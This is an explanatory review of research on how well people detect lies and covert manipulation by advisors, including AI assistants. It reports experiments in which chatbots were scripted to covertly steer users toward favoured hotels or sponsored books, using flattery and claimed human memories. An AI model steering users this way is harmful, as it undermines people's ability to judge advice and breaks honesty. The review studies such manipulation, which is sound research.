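# How well ordinary people detect subtle manipulation by an advisor they rely on

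## What does it mean to detect manipulation, and how is it measured?

Detecting manipulation means recognising that someone is trying to influence a person's decision without giving them a fair chance to judge the matter. This ability matters most when people rely on an advisor, meaning a person or AI system whose recommendations they use to make a decision. Advisors include doctors, brokers, friends and chatbots. They often know more than the people they advise, and some gain from one choice rather than another. Psychologists have long studied the related skill of telling lies from truths, but experiments in which an AI assistant covertly favours one option are much newer.

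Suppose a traveller planning a week in Paris asks an AI assistant about two hotels. Hotel A pays the assistant's maker a commission, while Hotel B is cheaper and has better reviews. The assistant writes three warm sentences about Hotel A and one flat sentence about Hotel B, all of them true. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) showed 150 people nearly this exchange, without the commission. They instructed the language model to call the favoured hotel "a boutique gem" and give the other exactly one plain sentence, although the favoured hotel had lower Google ratings and a higher nightly price. Both hotels were real listings, so a suspicious participant could have looked them up.

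### Lying, misleading, persuading and manipulating

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) traditionally defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to another person so that they will believe it. On this definition, the assistant has not lied, but true statements can still mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers would call her answer a lie because she means to deceive, but it is usually called misleading or paltering. The hotel descriptions are similar but milder, since the only false thing they suggest is that their warmth reflects the hotel.

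If the assistant had instead written that Hotel A pays a commission, and then listed the hotel's good points, that would have been open persuasion, because the traveller could have discounted the praise and checked the list. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes roughly this distinction. It says that rational persuasion has transparent goals and works only if the evidence survives scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Steering is a looser term for pushing someone towards an option that the advisor has its own reason to favour. A shop assistant who openly works on commission can steer customers without manipulating them.

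A workable definition of manipulation is influence that hides its aim or works through a weakness in judgment, so that the target cannot weigh it as a reason. The hotel case fits both parts of this definition, because the traveller does not know about the commission and three sentences are more persuasive than one for reasons unrelated to the hotel's quality.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, of a kind the target could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone. Neither the pressure nor the purpose is hidden, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative, along with guilt trips and peer pressure. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)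 treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Defining manipulation as hidden influence may also include too much. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that if an influence counts as hidden whenever nobody has declared it, any influence from unlabelled AI output would be manipulative.

The obvious alternative, defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis (if they worked as advertised), and it leaves out guilt trips because their targets still deliberate. If it means any non-rational influence, it includes graphic anti-smoking pictures and dressing up for a job interview. Later accounts try to repair the idea. Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false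 belief, a misplaced emotion or a weak-willed choice. Michael Klenk requires only that the influencer disregard whether its method reveals reasons to the target. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists, only better and worse examples. The two-part definition above is closest to one that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Like his, it is open to the standard complaint that it doesn't explain what its two parts have in common, but it is good enough for counting which people notice which tactics.

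The dispute does affect measured detection rates, though. If manipulation is hard to notice by definition, detection rates will be low partly for that reason, and a traveller who notices the advisor's slant does not count as having been manipulated. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by labelling messages according to the instructions they gave the advisor, but those labels are imperfect. When the two lead researchers on the hotel experiment read a sample of transcripts without knowing the script, each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 turns that were supposed to contain it. The six turns that each researcher did not flag may have contained no manipulation for a participant to detect.

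### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Once each message has a label, a person's response can fall into one of four boxes.

| | Person flags the message | Person lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative message | Hit | Miss |
| Honest message | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of manipulative messages that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages they flag. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the share of that type of message left unflagged, so these two rates describe the person's whole performance.

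Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for faint sounds and lights, supplies a way of reading them. Each message leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. Manipulative messages leave more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, since some honest praise sounds oily and some slanted praise sounds fair. The reader speaks up when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two standard formulas:

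d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that manipulative messages arouse and the average that honest ones arouse. It is zero when a person cannot tell the two apart. The criterion c is zero for someone who favors neither answer, positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence before calling a message manipulative, and negative for someone who needs little.

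For example, suppose Anna and Ben each read 100 slanted hotel descriptions and 100 fair ones. Both flag 60 of the slanted ones, but Anna flags only 10 of the fair ones, while Ben flags 50.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 | −0.13 |

An experimenter who showed Anna and Ben only slanted descriptions would report that they detect manipulation equally well, when in fact Anna is fairly good at it and Ben is close to chance. A third reader who flagged every message without reading it would beat them both, with a hit rate of 100%. A hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of detection, because "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion" (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

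Overall accuracy is not a safe substitute for d′. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people on a memory test in which half the items are old and half are new. The first has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and gets 84% right. The second has rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they separate old from new equally well, but the second is more willing to say "old".

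A strict criterion can also be sensible. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the value-maximising threshold rises with the ratio of honest to faulty items and with the harm a false alarm does. If there are nine honest messages for every manipulative one and every outcome has equal stakes, a reader should object only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear in a manipulative message as in an honest one. Somebody who rarely objects to a usually honest advisor may therefore be quite good at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, so the hit rate alone cannot show how well they detect manipulation.

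### Three measures and three answers

To tell whether people have noticed manipulation, researchers have mostly let them flag it during the conversation, questioned them afterwards, or looked at what they chose.

The flag comes closest to what a watchful user would do in real life. In the hotel experiment, a button for reporting suspicious messages stayed on the screen throughout two conversations, which contained ten scripted manipulations between them. Four in five participants never used it on any of the ten. They may have noticed nothing, or noticed something but thought it too trivial to report, or wanted to continue the conversation. Their d′ has no finite value, because z of zero is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two common remedies, which are to set d′ to zero when both rates are zero, or to add a half to the counts of hits and false alarms and one to the number of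 messages of each kind. Neither remedy measures the sensitivity of a participant who flagged none of the ten manipulative turns and none of the eighteen others. The second gives such a participant a d′ of about 0.25, purely because there were fewer manipulative turns than honest ones.

Readers who were looking for the slant, however, could see it. The two researchers found 45 of the 51 scripted turns and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 99 neutral ones, a d′ of about 3.2. Comparing them with the participants is hardly fair, since they had written definitions, had designed the study and did not have to plan a holiday as they read. But their result rules out the explanation that there was nothing to see. The researchers were doing prompted detection, which means noticing manipulation after someone has raised the possibility, while unprompted detection means noticing it when nobody has. The difference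 is one of degree, because even a permanent report button is a small hint. A stricter test of unprompted detection would count only the complaints people made of their own accord.

Questions asked afterwards are a stronger prompt. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 e-book readers pick a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. In one condition, a chatbot promoted the sponsored titles. When asked later whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, 22.3% of that group said yes. The paper's main detection figure is lower, at 17.9%, because it also accounts for whether people identified the sponsored books correctly. Those who said no scored zero, and those who said yes scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored, which averaged 80.1%. People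 therefore failed mostly because they did not notice the steering, rather than because they named the wrong books.

Whether the 22.3% figure reflects more than idle suspicion depends on how many people report bias when the chatbot is not promoting anything. The nearest comparison is a condition in which the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The published scores imply that roughly 10% of that group reported bias. Treating this as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is weak but above zero. The true d′ is probably somewhat higher, because listing sponsored books first is also a bias and some of the people who reported it were right.

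Asking people afterwards whether they were manipulated can put the idea in their heads. An accurate answer also requires them to remember the exchange and know what influenced them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns against testing for covertness by asking people whether they are aware of a system's behaviour, because they can be mistaken about how the system operates.

Measuring people's choices avoids relying on self-report. In the book experiment, 61.2% of people with the persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored title, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top. Picking at random would have produced about 20%. A gap like that is strong evidence of influence on the group, but it can't be used to tell which readers the chatbot swayed, because some would have picked the same book anyway, or which readers noticed the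 persuasion.

The size of a measured effect depends on the comparison group. Participants in the hotel experiment who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the scripted steers, but no group talked to an unslanted assistant, so the figure combines the effect of the slant with people's ordinary willingness to accept suggestions. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues recorded both beliefs and commitments of money, and compared people who chatted with a model to people who read information cards that were also slanted. Their results therefore show how much more a chat influenced people than slanted reading did, and would understate the difference from a neutral source if the cards themselves influenced participants.

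Some researchers record beliefs instead of purchases. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after asking a chatbot for everyday advice. They scored the conversations with four existing automated measures of manipulation or persuasion, but the scores did not track how much beliefs had changed. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success. A hit rate gives equal credit for detecting a cue that had no effect and one that changed someone's decision.

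### Recognition and resistance

People recognize manipulation when they say they are being manipulated, and they resist it when they don't do what the manipulator wants. Either can happen without the other. A traveller who always books the cheaper room resists the assistant's slanted praise of Hotel A without noticing the slant. Another may notice it and still book Hotel A because it is near the station.

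People can also recognize manipulation to different degrees. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed people who had talked to a manipulative chatbot, and one described a feeling that it was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". That would count as detection on a yes-or-no question about bias, but not on a question that asked for the tactic or the aim.

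In the hotel experiment, how often participants flagged manipulation did not closely match how often they resisted it. They flagged flattery 4.0% of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77.0% of the time. They flagged the assistant's claims to human memories and sensations more often, at 14.0%, but still went along 73.3% of the time. One kind of warning, which appeared at the moment of the manipulation and needed no reply, cut overall compliance from 71.7% to 53.7% without a matching rise in flags or reported awareness.

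The book experiment is the opposite case. Before learning its purpose, participants could keep their chosen book or swap it for a dollar. The researchers then explained the scheme, named the sponsored titles and offered the swap again. Among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points, so most of those who had kept it the first time kept it again despite knowing about the scheme. Some of them may have had good reason to, since the sponsorship was random and a sponsored book could still be a good one.

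## How well do people tell lies from truths when asked to judge?

Most of the evidence on detection concerns lies rather than slanted advice, and it comes from people who knew they were looking for lies. In the usual experiment, researchers film college students telling the truth or lying on instruction, perhaps about their own opinions or something they have just watched. The researchers then play the recordings to other students, who don't know the speakers and have to decide whether each speaker was lying. These judges normally have to answer on the spot, without asking questions or looking anything up, and about half of what they hear is false.

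The judges' scores therefore measure prompted detection, by people who have nothing to go on except the message and the speaker's manner.

### What 54% means

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents written between 1941 and 2005, with 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 41 people each judged 16 messages, each 52 seconds long and from a different speaker. People were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

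This result varies little between studies. Half of the samples had an average accuracy between 50% and 58%. The highest average was 73%, but Bond and DePaulo think the occasional high score is most likely due to chance. Police officers and other professionals did no better than laypeople who judged the same messages. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, viewers believed 56% of true videos and 52% of false ones, so they were, if anything, slightly less accurate than people in the earlier studies.

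In signal detection terms, the pooled hit rate is 0.47 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, so:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

c = −½ [z(0.47) + z(0.39)] = −½ (−0.08 − 0.28) = 0.18

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 samples and got a slightly higher average of 0.24. By either figure, the typical judge is about as good as Ben, the weaker of the two hotel readers. A judge with a d′ of 0.20 who heard one lie and one truth and had to say which was which would be right about 56% of the time.

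The positive criterion reflects truth bias. Judges called about 56% of the messages truthful, although only about half of them were. Removing this bias would barely improve accuracy, because an unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.24 would still get only 54.8% right. But differences in the criterion explain much of the variation between studies. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to doubt more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53), so a high rate of catching lies often reflects only the judges' suspicion.

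Bond and DePaulo also report an effect size, d, of roughly 0.40, which is easy to confuse with d′. Both reflect people's tendency to believe truths more often than lies, by eight or nine percentage points. The effect size d is that gap divided by how much judges vary in the share of messages they believe. Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average suspicion that lies and truths arouse, divided by how much suspicion varies from message to message.

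The difference matters because d depends on the length of the test. Suppose each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, and judges differ only by luck. The share of messages of each kind that they believe will vary by about 17 points from judge to judge, and d will be roughly 0.5. If each judge hears 32 truths and 32 lies, luck averages out more, so the variation halves and d doubles to about 1, although nobody has become better at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that an effect size of 0.40 is larger than about 60% of those in social psychology. The ability is therefore real, but the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to believe a particular message is 0.20.

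### Accuracy when most messages are honest

Because people lean towards belief, they do better on truths than on lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher who has studied deception for more than 30 years, calls this the veracity effect. It has an awkward consequence for any single accuracy figure, which Hee Sun Park and Levine set out in 2001 in a simple formula. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes it as a weighted average:

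accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Putting in 61% and 47% gives the following results, next to those of somebody who believes everything.

| Share of messages that are lies | Accuracy of a typical judge | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% |
| 1% | 60.9% | 99% |

The typical judge misses 53% of the lies in both the top and bottom rows. Accuracy is higher in the bottom row only because more of the messages are true. A person who believes every message scores 99% there without catching a single lie. When most messages are honest, overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of whether people catch the dishonest ones.

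Software also has trouble telling lies from truths. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of programs that classify statements as true or false from their wording. In datasets where 90% of the statements were of one kind, the programs' predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would score by always giving the more common answer.

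Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, 343 heard exactly half lies and half truths, so the famous 54% accuracy figure applies to settings where half of all statements are lies. Levine and Kim Serota reanalysed the meta-analysis in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of the near-universal 50–50 split. They drew on Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume honesty. Levine argues that averaging accuracy across truths and lies can mislead, and that an accuracy figure from one mix of truths and lies does not apply to another.

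The formula also assumes that the 61% and 47% stay the same as lies become rarer, but they may not. People who expect honesty might judge fewer messages to be lies, whether true or false, which would raise their accuracy on truths and lower it on lies. Bond and DePaulo add that liars who can choose where to lie should choose places where people are trusting. They suggest that the craftiest liars tell the truth about small things to build a reputation, and save their lies for when the reward is largest. An advisor who gives sound advice about museums and trains, and slants only the choice of hotel, would be doing much the same, so the 47% is probably too high for such an advisor.

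### Wrong cues or weak cues?

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why people are so bad at telling lies from truths. One is that they look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. The other explanation is that liars and truth-tellers behave much the same. A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues covered 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no connection with lying. Teaching people better cues will help only if the first explanation is right.

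In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations with four meta-analyses. They used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people use imperfect cues to judge what they can't observe directly. A doctor, for example, infers a disease from its symptoms, and a person judging whether someone is lying relies on cues such as hesitations and missing details.

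They first measured how 66 cues correlated with people's verdicts, using 153 groups of speakers. What people do differed from what they say they do. Speakers who made more eye contact seemed only slightly less deceptive (a correlation of −0.15), while those who came across as competent seemed much less deceptive (−0.59). Ambivalent speakers seemed more deceptive (0.49).

Hartwig and Bond then compared the cues that make people seem deceptive with those that go along with actual lying. Across 57 cues, the two sets of correlations matched fairly well (r = 0.59), and they matched more closely (r = 0.72) in 25 groups of speakers for which the same researchers had measured both. They found no evidence that people mistook signs of honesty for signs of lying or the reverse. People relied on roughly the right cues, and the clearest discrepancy was in how strong those cues were. The average cue had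 a correlation of about 0.25 with seeming deceptive but only 0.09 with being deceptive.

The last of the four meta-analyses combined several cues at once and split accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match between the two

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy here is the correlation between people's verdicts and the truth. The 0.36 measures how well a statistical model can predict from the cues whether a speaker is lying, and the 0.63 measures how well a similar model can predict whether judges will think the speaker is lying. The 0.93 is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It would be 1 if judges weighted the cues in the same proportions as the model that best predicts lying.

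Judges' accuracy would rise most if lying were more predictable. If it were as predictable as the things people judge in other lens-model studies, where predictability averages 0.80, the same judges' accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.47. With the other factors unchanged, applying their present rule with perfect consistency would raise accuracy to 0.33, and a perfect match between the cues they use and the cues that indicate lying would raise it to only 0.23.

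Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other three numbers by assuming that the errors of the two models are unrelated. They acknowledge that the true value could be between 0.73 and 0.86 if the errors are related as they are in other fields. Even at 0.73, a perfect match would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so their conclusion that weak cues are the main problem still holds, at least for the cues researchers have recorded.

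Cues that are weak on average could still be strong in a few people. Levine thinks that people beat chance because a small minority of liars lie so badly that they give themselves away, while most of the rest are undetectable. The pooled figures fit this idea. If 13% of lies were obvious to everyone, and judges flagged 39% of all other messages at random, they would flag 47% of lies, as they do. On this account, a d′ of 0.20 overstates how well people can detect a competent liar.

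More recent work on written statements indicates that words contain more clues to lying than an unaided listener picks up. Loconte and colleagues put the average accuracy of automated lie detection at 74.4% for an even mix of truths and lies, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3. People who score transcripts against a checklist, or who use special interviewing techniques, also reach about 70%, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). The 74.4% figure is probably too high, because fewer than a quarter of the programs were tested on data from a different source than their training data, and only 12.46% of the reports used statements that could be fully verified.

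Language models without special training for the task perform much more like people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements, half of them deceptive. The models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements truthful. When the models were guided by each of seven theories of deception, their average accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8%, but the share of statements they called truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The theories mostly changed the models' criterion and had little effect on their sensitivity.

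### Confidence is no guide

People's confidence in their judgments of whether someone is lying is almost unrelated to their accuracy, so a confident verdict is not a much safer basis for action than a hesitant one. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, which is not significantly different from zero.

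Judges were more confident when they tended to rate messages as truthful, whether or not the messages were true, and when they were closer to the speaker. A user's certainty that a familiar advisor is honest may therefore reflect little more than familiarity and trust. On this evidence, someone who insists that an advisor is lying is also about as likely to be right as someone who only wonders.

### From strangers' lies to an advisor's slant

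In experiments that compared media directly, people judged written transcripts about as well as sound alone or sound with picture, and only a picture without sound made them worse, Bond and DePaulo report. *I told you so* likewise found that the format of a statement made no significant difference to how well people told truths from lies. The 54% is therefore a fair starting point for lies that people read, including those from an AI assistant that works in text. The assistant's lack of a face or voice may matter less than the fact that its prose usually sounds competent. In Hartwig and Bond's data, competence was one of the strongest reasons for judges to believe a speaker, yet its correlation with actual lying was −0.02 (in only three small samples).

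Extrapolating from lies to slanted truths is a bigger step. In nearly two-thirds of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, the deception was outright fabrication, but real deceivers more often mix false details into a true account. In *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, typical deceptive statements were two-thirds true, and a language model trained to distinguish them from fully truthful ones was only 64% accurate. The hotel assistant's descriptions, by contrast, contained no false statements.

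But slant can also be easier to see than a lie, because a reader can compare how an advisor treats two hotels, while someone watching a filmed stranger describe an event has no such comparison to make. Ordinary readers who know only that some of the advice may be slanted could have a d′ almost anywhere between 0.20 and the 3.2 that the two researchers achieved on the hotel transcripts, and research on lying cannot narrow that range.

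Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and speaker had met before the experiment, so their results are limited evidence about advisors whom people already know. A little exposure to the speaker beforehand raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9% in experiments that tested its effect. But people who were talking to the speaker judged 65% of messages truthful, compared with 56% for onlookers. Regular users of an assistant have plenty of exposure to it, which might make them more accurate, but they are also its conversation partners, which might make them more inclined to believe it.

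The experiments are harder than real life in one respect, because people must judge without time, background facts or any knowledge of what the speaker stands to gain. Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, the answers were mostly physical evidence or information from somebody else, often days, weeks or months after the lie. Knowing the speaker's motive also helps. Jurors discount an expert witness who has taken a fee, and a traveller who found out about the commission could do the same.

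The judges in these experiments had to decide whether each message was truthful, and they still believed most of them. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are even more trusting in everyday life, where they accept much of what they hear without considering whether it is true.

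## How often do people become suspicious when nobody prompts them?

Levine's truth-default theory concerns this unthinking acceptance. Truth-biased judges consider whether a speaker is lying, but people in the truth default do not think of the possibility at all. In *Truth Default Theory*, Levine traces the idea to his first deception experiment, published with Steve McCornack in 1990. They made some judges suspicious, but even those judges leaned towards belief.

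If Levine is right, the prompted judging behind the usual 54% accuracy seldom happens in ordinary life.

### From belief to suspicion

According to the theory, a listener starts out believing the speaker passively and continues to do so until something raises a doubt. Levine calls such an event a trigger. Armstrong, Jones and Siami Namin, in *How Perceptions of Caller Honesty Vary During Vishing Attacks*, list five:

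- the listener becomes aware of a motive for lying
- the speaker's manner seems dishonest
- the speaker's statements contradict each other
- a statement conflicts with known facts
- somebody else warns the listener

A trigger makes the listener start assessing the message only if it is strong enough to cross a threshold. The listener might then question the speaker or look for evidence. If they find enough evidence, they conclude that the speaker is lying. Otherwise they go back to believing the speaker. Novotny, Carr and colleagues argue in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* that people discover lies in a similar order outside the laboratory. A speaker's manner can arouse suspicion, and the listener then searches for the hard evidence that exposes the lie.

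The hotel assistant that earns a secret commission gives the traveller none of these triggers. The traveller can't see the motive, the tone is friendly, the descriptions don't contradict each other and every sentence is true. Looking up the ratings would reveal the slant, but the traveller has no reason to do so until something else raises a doubt. A warning from a third party might help, although listeners may question the accuser's motives too. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* reports an experiment with 209 people in which voters' views of a politician whom a journalist had accused of deception depended on whether they thought the journalist had a reason to deceive.

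### Why belief is usually right

Believing people by default is less risky when lies are rare, and most people report telling few. Serota et al. (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in a 24-hour period. Sixty percent said none, and 5% of the sample told almost half of all the lies. In a later diary study, which HealthDay covered, about 630 people recorded their lies every day for three months. They logged more than 116,000, or about two per person per day. Three-quarters of them consistently told between zero and two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six. Lies made up 7% of the participants' communication, and almost 90% of the lies were white lies.

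On these figures, someone who believes everything they hear is right about 93% of the time, and less than 1% of what they hear is a lie more serious than a white lie. The figures depend on people reporting their own lies accurately, but Serota and Levine (2014), who found a similar split between everyday and prolific liars in Britain, cite research in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying.

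The 7% is an average across many speakers and subjects, so it is a poor guide to how honest any particular advisor is. People mostly lie when they have a reason to, and a broker who earns more from one fund has a reason every time that fund comes up. Participants were also counting lies, so the figure would leave out statements that were true but slanted. A person who believes everyone could therefore be right 93% of the time overall but wrong almost every time about the one choice where their advisor earns a commission.

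### What people think about when nobody asks

Asking people about honesty prompts them to think about it, so researchers who want to know whether people consider it unprompted can instead ask what thoughts they had and count how many concern honesty. This method is called thought-listing. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, describes two such experiments, the first conducted with Levine. Participants watched taped interviews about the speakers' lives or interviewed a member of the research team. Some listed their thoughts before anyone mentioned lying, while others first answered a question about whether the speaker was honest. Clare's dissertation added a third experiment, in which 186 students watched a ten-minute job interview, some with instructions to look for lies.

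| Experiment | Thoughts about honesty, listed first | Thoughts about honesty, listed after a question about it |
|---|---|---|
| Taped interviews (72 people) | 4.23% of messages | 23.93% of messages |
| Face-to-face interviews (68 people) | Under 1% of messages | 8.46% of messages |
| Job interview, no instructions (124 people) | 0.42 per person | 0.72 per person |
| Job interview, instructions to look for lies (62 people) | 0.79 per person | 1.54 per person |

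Each interview in the first two experiments contained 16 messages, so at a rate of 4.23%, the average participant mentioned honesty for fewer than one of them. Suspicion was probably rarer still, because the coders also counted thoughts that the speaker seemed truthful. But participants could easily have had faint doubts that they didn't write down.

Asking participants about honesty made them more than five times as likely to mention it in the first two experiments. Researchers' questions may therefore prompt much of the suspicion that people report after an experiment.

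Clare's own experiment tested whether people become more watchful when they have something at stake. Some participants heard that the applicant wanted a job as a research assistant, which would hardly affect them, and others heard that she wanted a seat on an undergraduate advisory board, which might. The higher stakes raised the average number of thoughts about honesty only from 0.72 to 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stakes may still have been too low, since students in the advisory board group rated the interview's relevance to their lives at only 4.03 out of 7. An applicant for either position has an obvious motive to shade the truth, but that motive evidently isn't enough on its own to make most people write about honesty. People in the experiment listed about seven relevant thoughts on average, yet those who had received no instructions and no earlier question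 averaged less than half a thought about honesty.

Telling people to look for lies roughly doubled the number of thoughts about honesty. But 41% of all participants, with or without this instruction, wrote nothing about honesty, and about as many people commented on the applicant's neckline as on her truthfulness.

The same students gave a very different impression on a questionnaire. Even without instructions, they scored 5.26 out of 7 on a scale of how much they had considered her honesty, and these scores correlated only weakly with the thoughts they had listed (r = 0.33). Either the lists missed many of their doubts, or the students overestimated how watchful they had been. Psychology experiments that deceive participants have produced a similar mismatch. According to *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, several studies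 have found that participants who reported suspicion had behaved as if the deception had worked.

Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore got much the same result with video clips in a 2020 experiment. They showed each participant one of six clips, which included lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an absurd parody of one, then searched the thoughts that participants listed for words related to deception. They found little sign of disbelief except in response to the parody, and even extreme implausibility did not always make people doubt what they saw. A word search can miss disbelief expressed in other ways, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

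Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, extends the theory to AI with the example of students who used references that an AI system had made up. Looking up the references would have exposed the problem, but people seldom check a source they have no reason to doubt. Language models may have the same weakness when they read other people's messages. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* reports that GPT-4 did not suspect deception when researchers did not mention it.

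### Which requests raise suspicion?

Phone fraud is a useful test of the triggers because the caller wants something specific. Armstrong and colleagues had 24 people read accounts of eight real scam calls that had succeeded. Participants read a sentence or two at a time and rated the caller's honesty as they went, from 1 to 6, with 3.5 as neutral. In four calls, the caller asked for something sensitive, such as a PIN or password, and in the other four for something that seemed harmless, such as a manager's name.

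Participants' honesty ratings started high, averaging 5.08 out of 6 for callers who wanted sensitive information and 5.53 for callers whose requests seemed harmless. Ratings of the callers who wanted sensitive information had dropped to 2.45 before they asked for it, perhaps because they described unusual events, such as a system failure that the target had not noticed. In the three calls that allowed a direct comparison, the request lowered the average further, to 1.86. Ratings of the callers with harmless-seeming requests stayed above 5 throughout. One of these callers asked a technical support worker to visit a website, which gave the caller access to the company's network. Participants rated this caller's honesty at 5.69 at the moment of the request.

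Participants knew that some of the speakers might be deceitful, so Armstrong and colleagues measured truth bias rather than the truth default, although they describe any rating above neutral as a truth-default state. People who pick up the phone without such a warning would probably be more trusting. All eight calls were fraudulent, so the study didn't measure how often people wrongly suspect an honest caller. The results do suggest that people rely heavily on what others have taught them to guard against, since most have heard never to give out a PIN and few have been warned about warm descriptions of a hotel.

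### A default or an educated guess?

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) offer a very different explanation for the lack of suspicion. They argue that people do register lies, in reactions of the brain and body, but become consciously suspicious only when the cost of missing a lie exceeds the cost of showing distrust. Clare's participants mentioned honesty least often when they had to report their thoughts aloud after a real conversation, which fits this view, although holding a conversation also leaves less attention for judging it. But if people had a lot of hidden knowledge about who was lying, indirect questions such as "Does this person have to think hard?" should reveal it. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, cite a meta-analysis in which most indirect measures did no better than asking directly.

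In *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector"), Street (2015) agrees that people usually lean towards belief but denies that this is a default. On this account, people try to use evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or a lack of detail. When that evidence is weak, as it usually is, they rely more on what they know about the situation. For example, they might expect a friend to be truthful and a salesperson to lie. Truth bias is then an informed guess, and people who expect lies should be biased towards disbelief instead.

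When most people lie and listeners expect them to, Street predicts that listeners' accuracy will rise as lies become more common, and takes Levine's theory to predict that it will fall. Suppose nine statements in ten are lies. Judges with the usual accuracy of 61% on truths and 47% on lies would be right 48.4% of the time. If they adjusted to the situation by reversing their bias, so that they got 47% of truths and 61% of lies right, they would be right 59.6% of the time.

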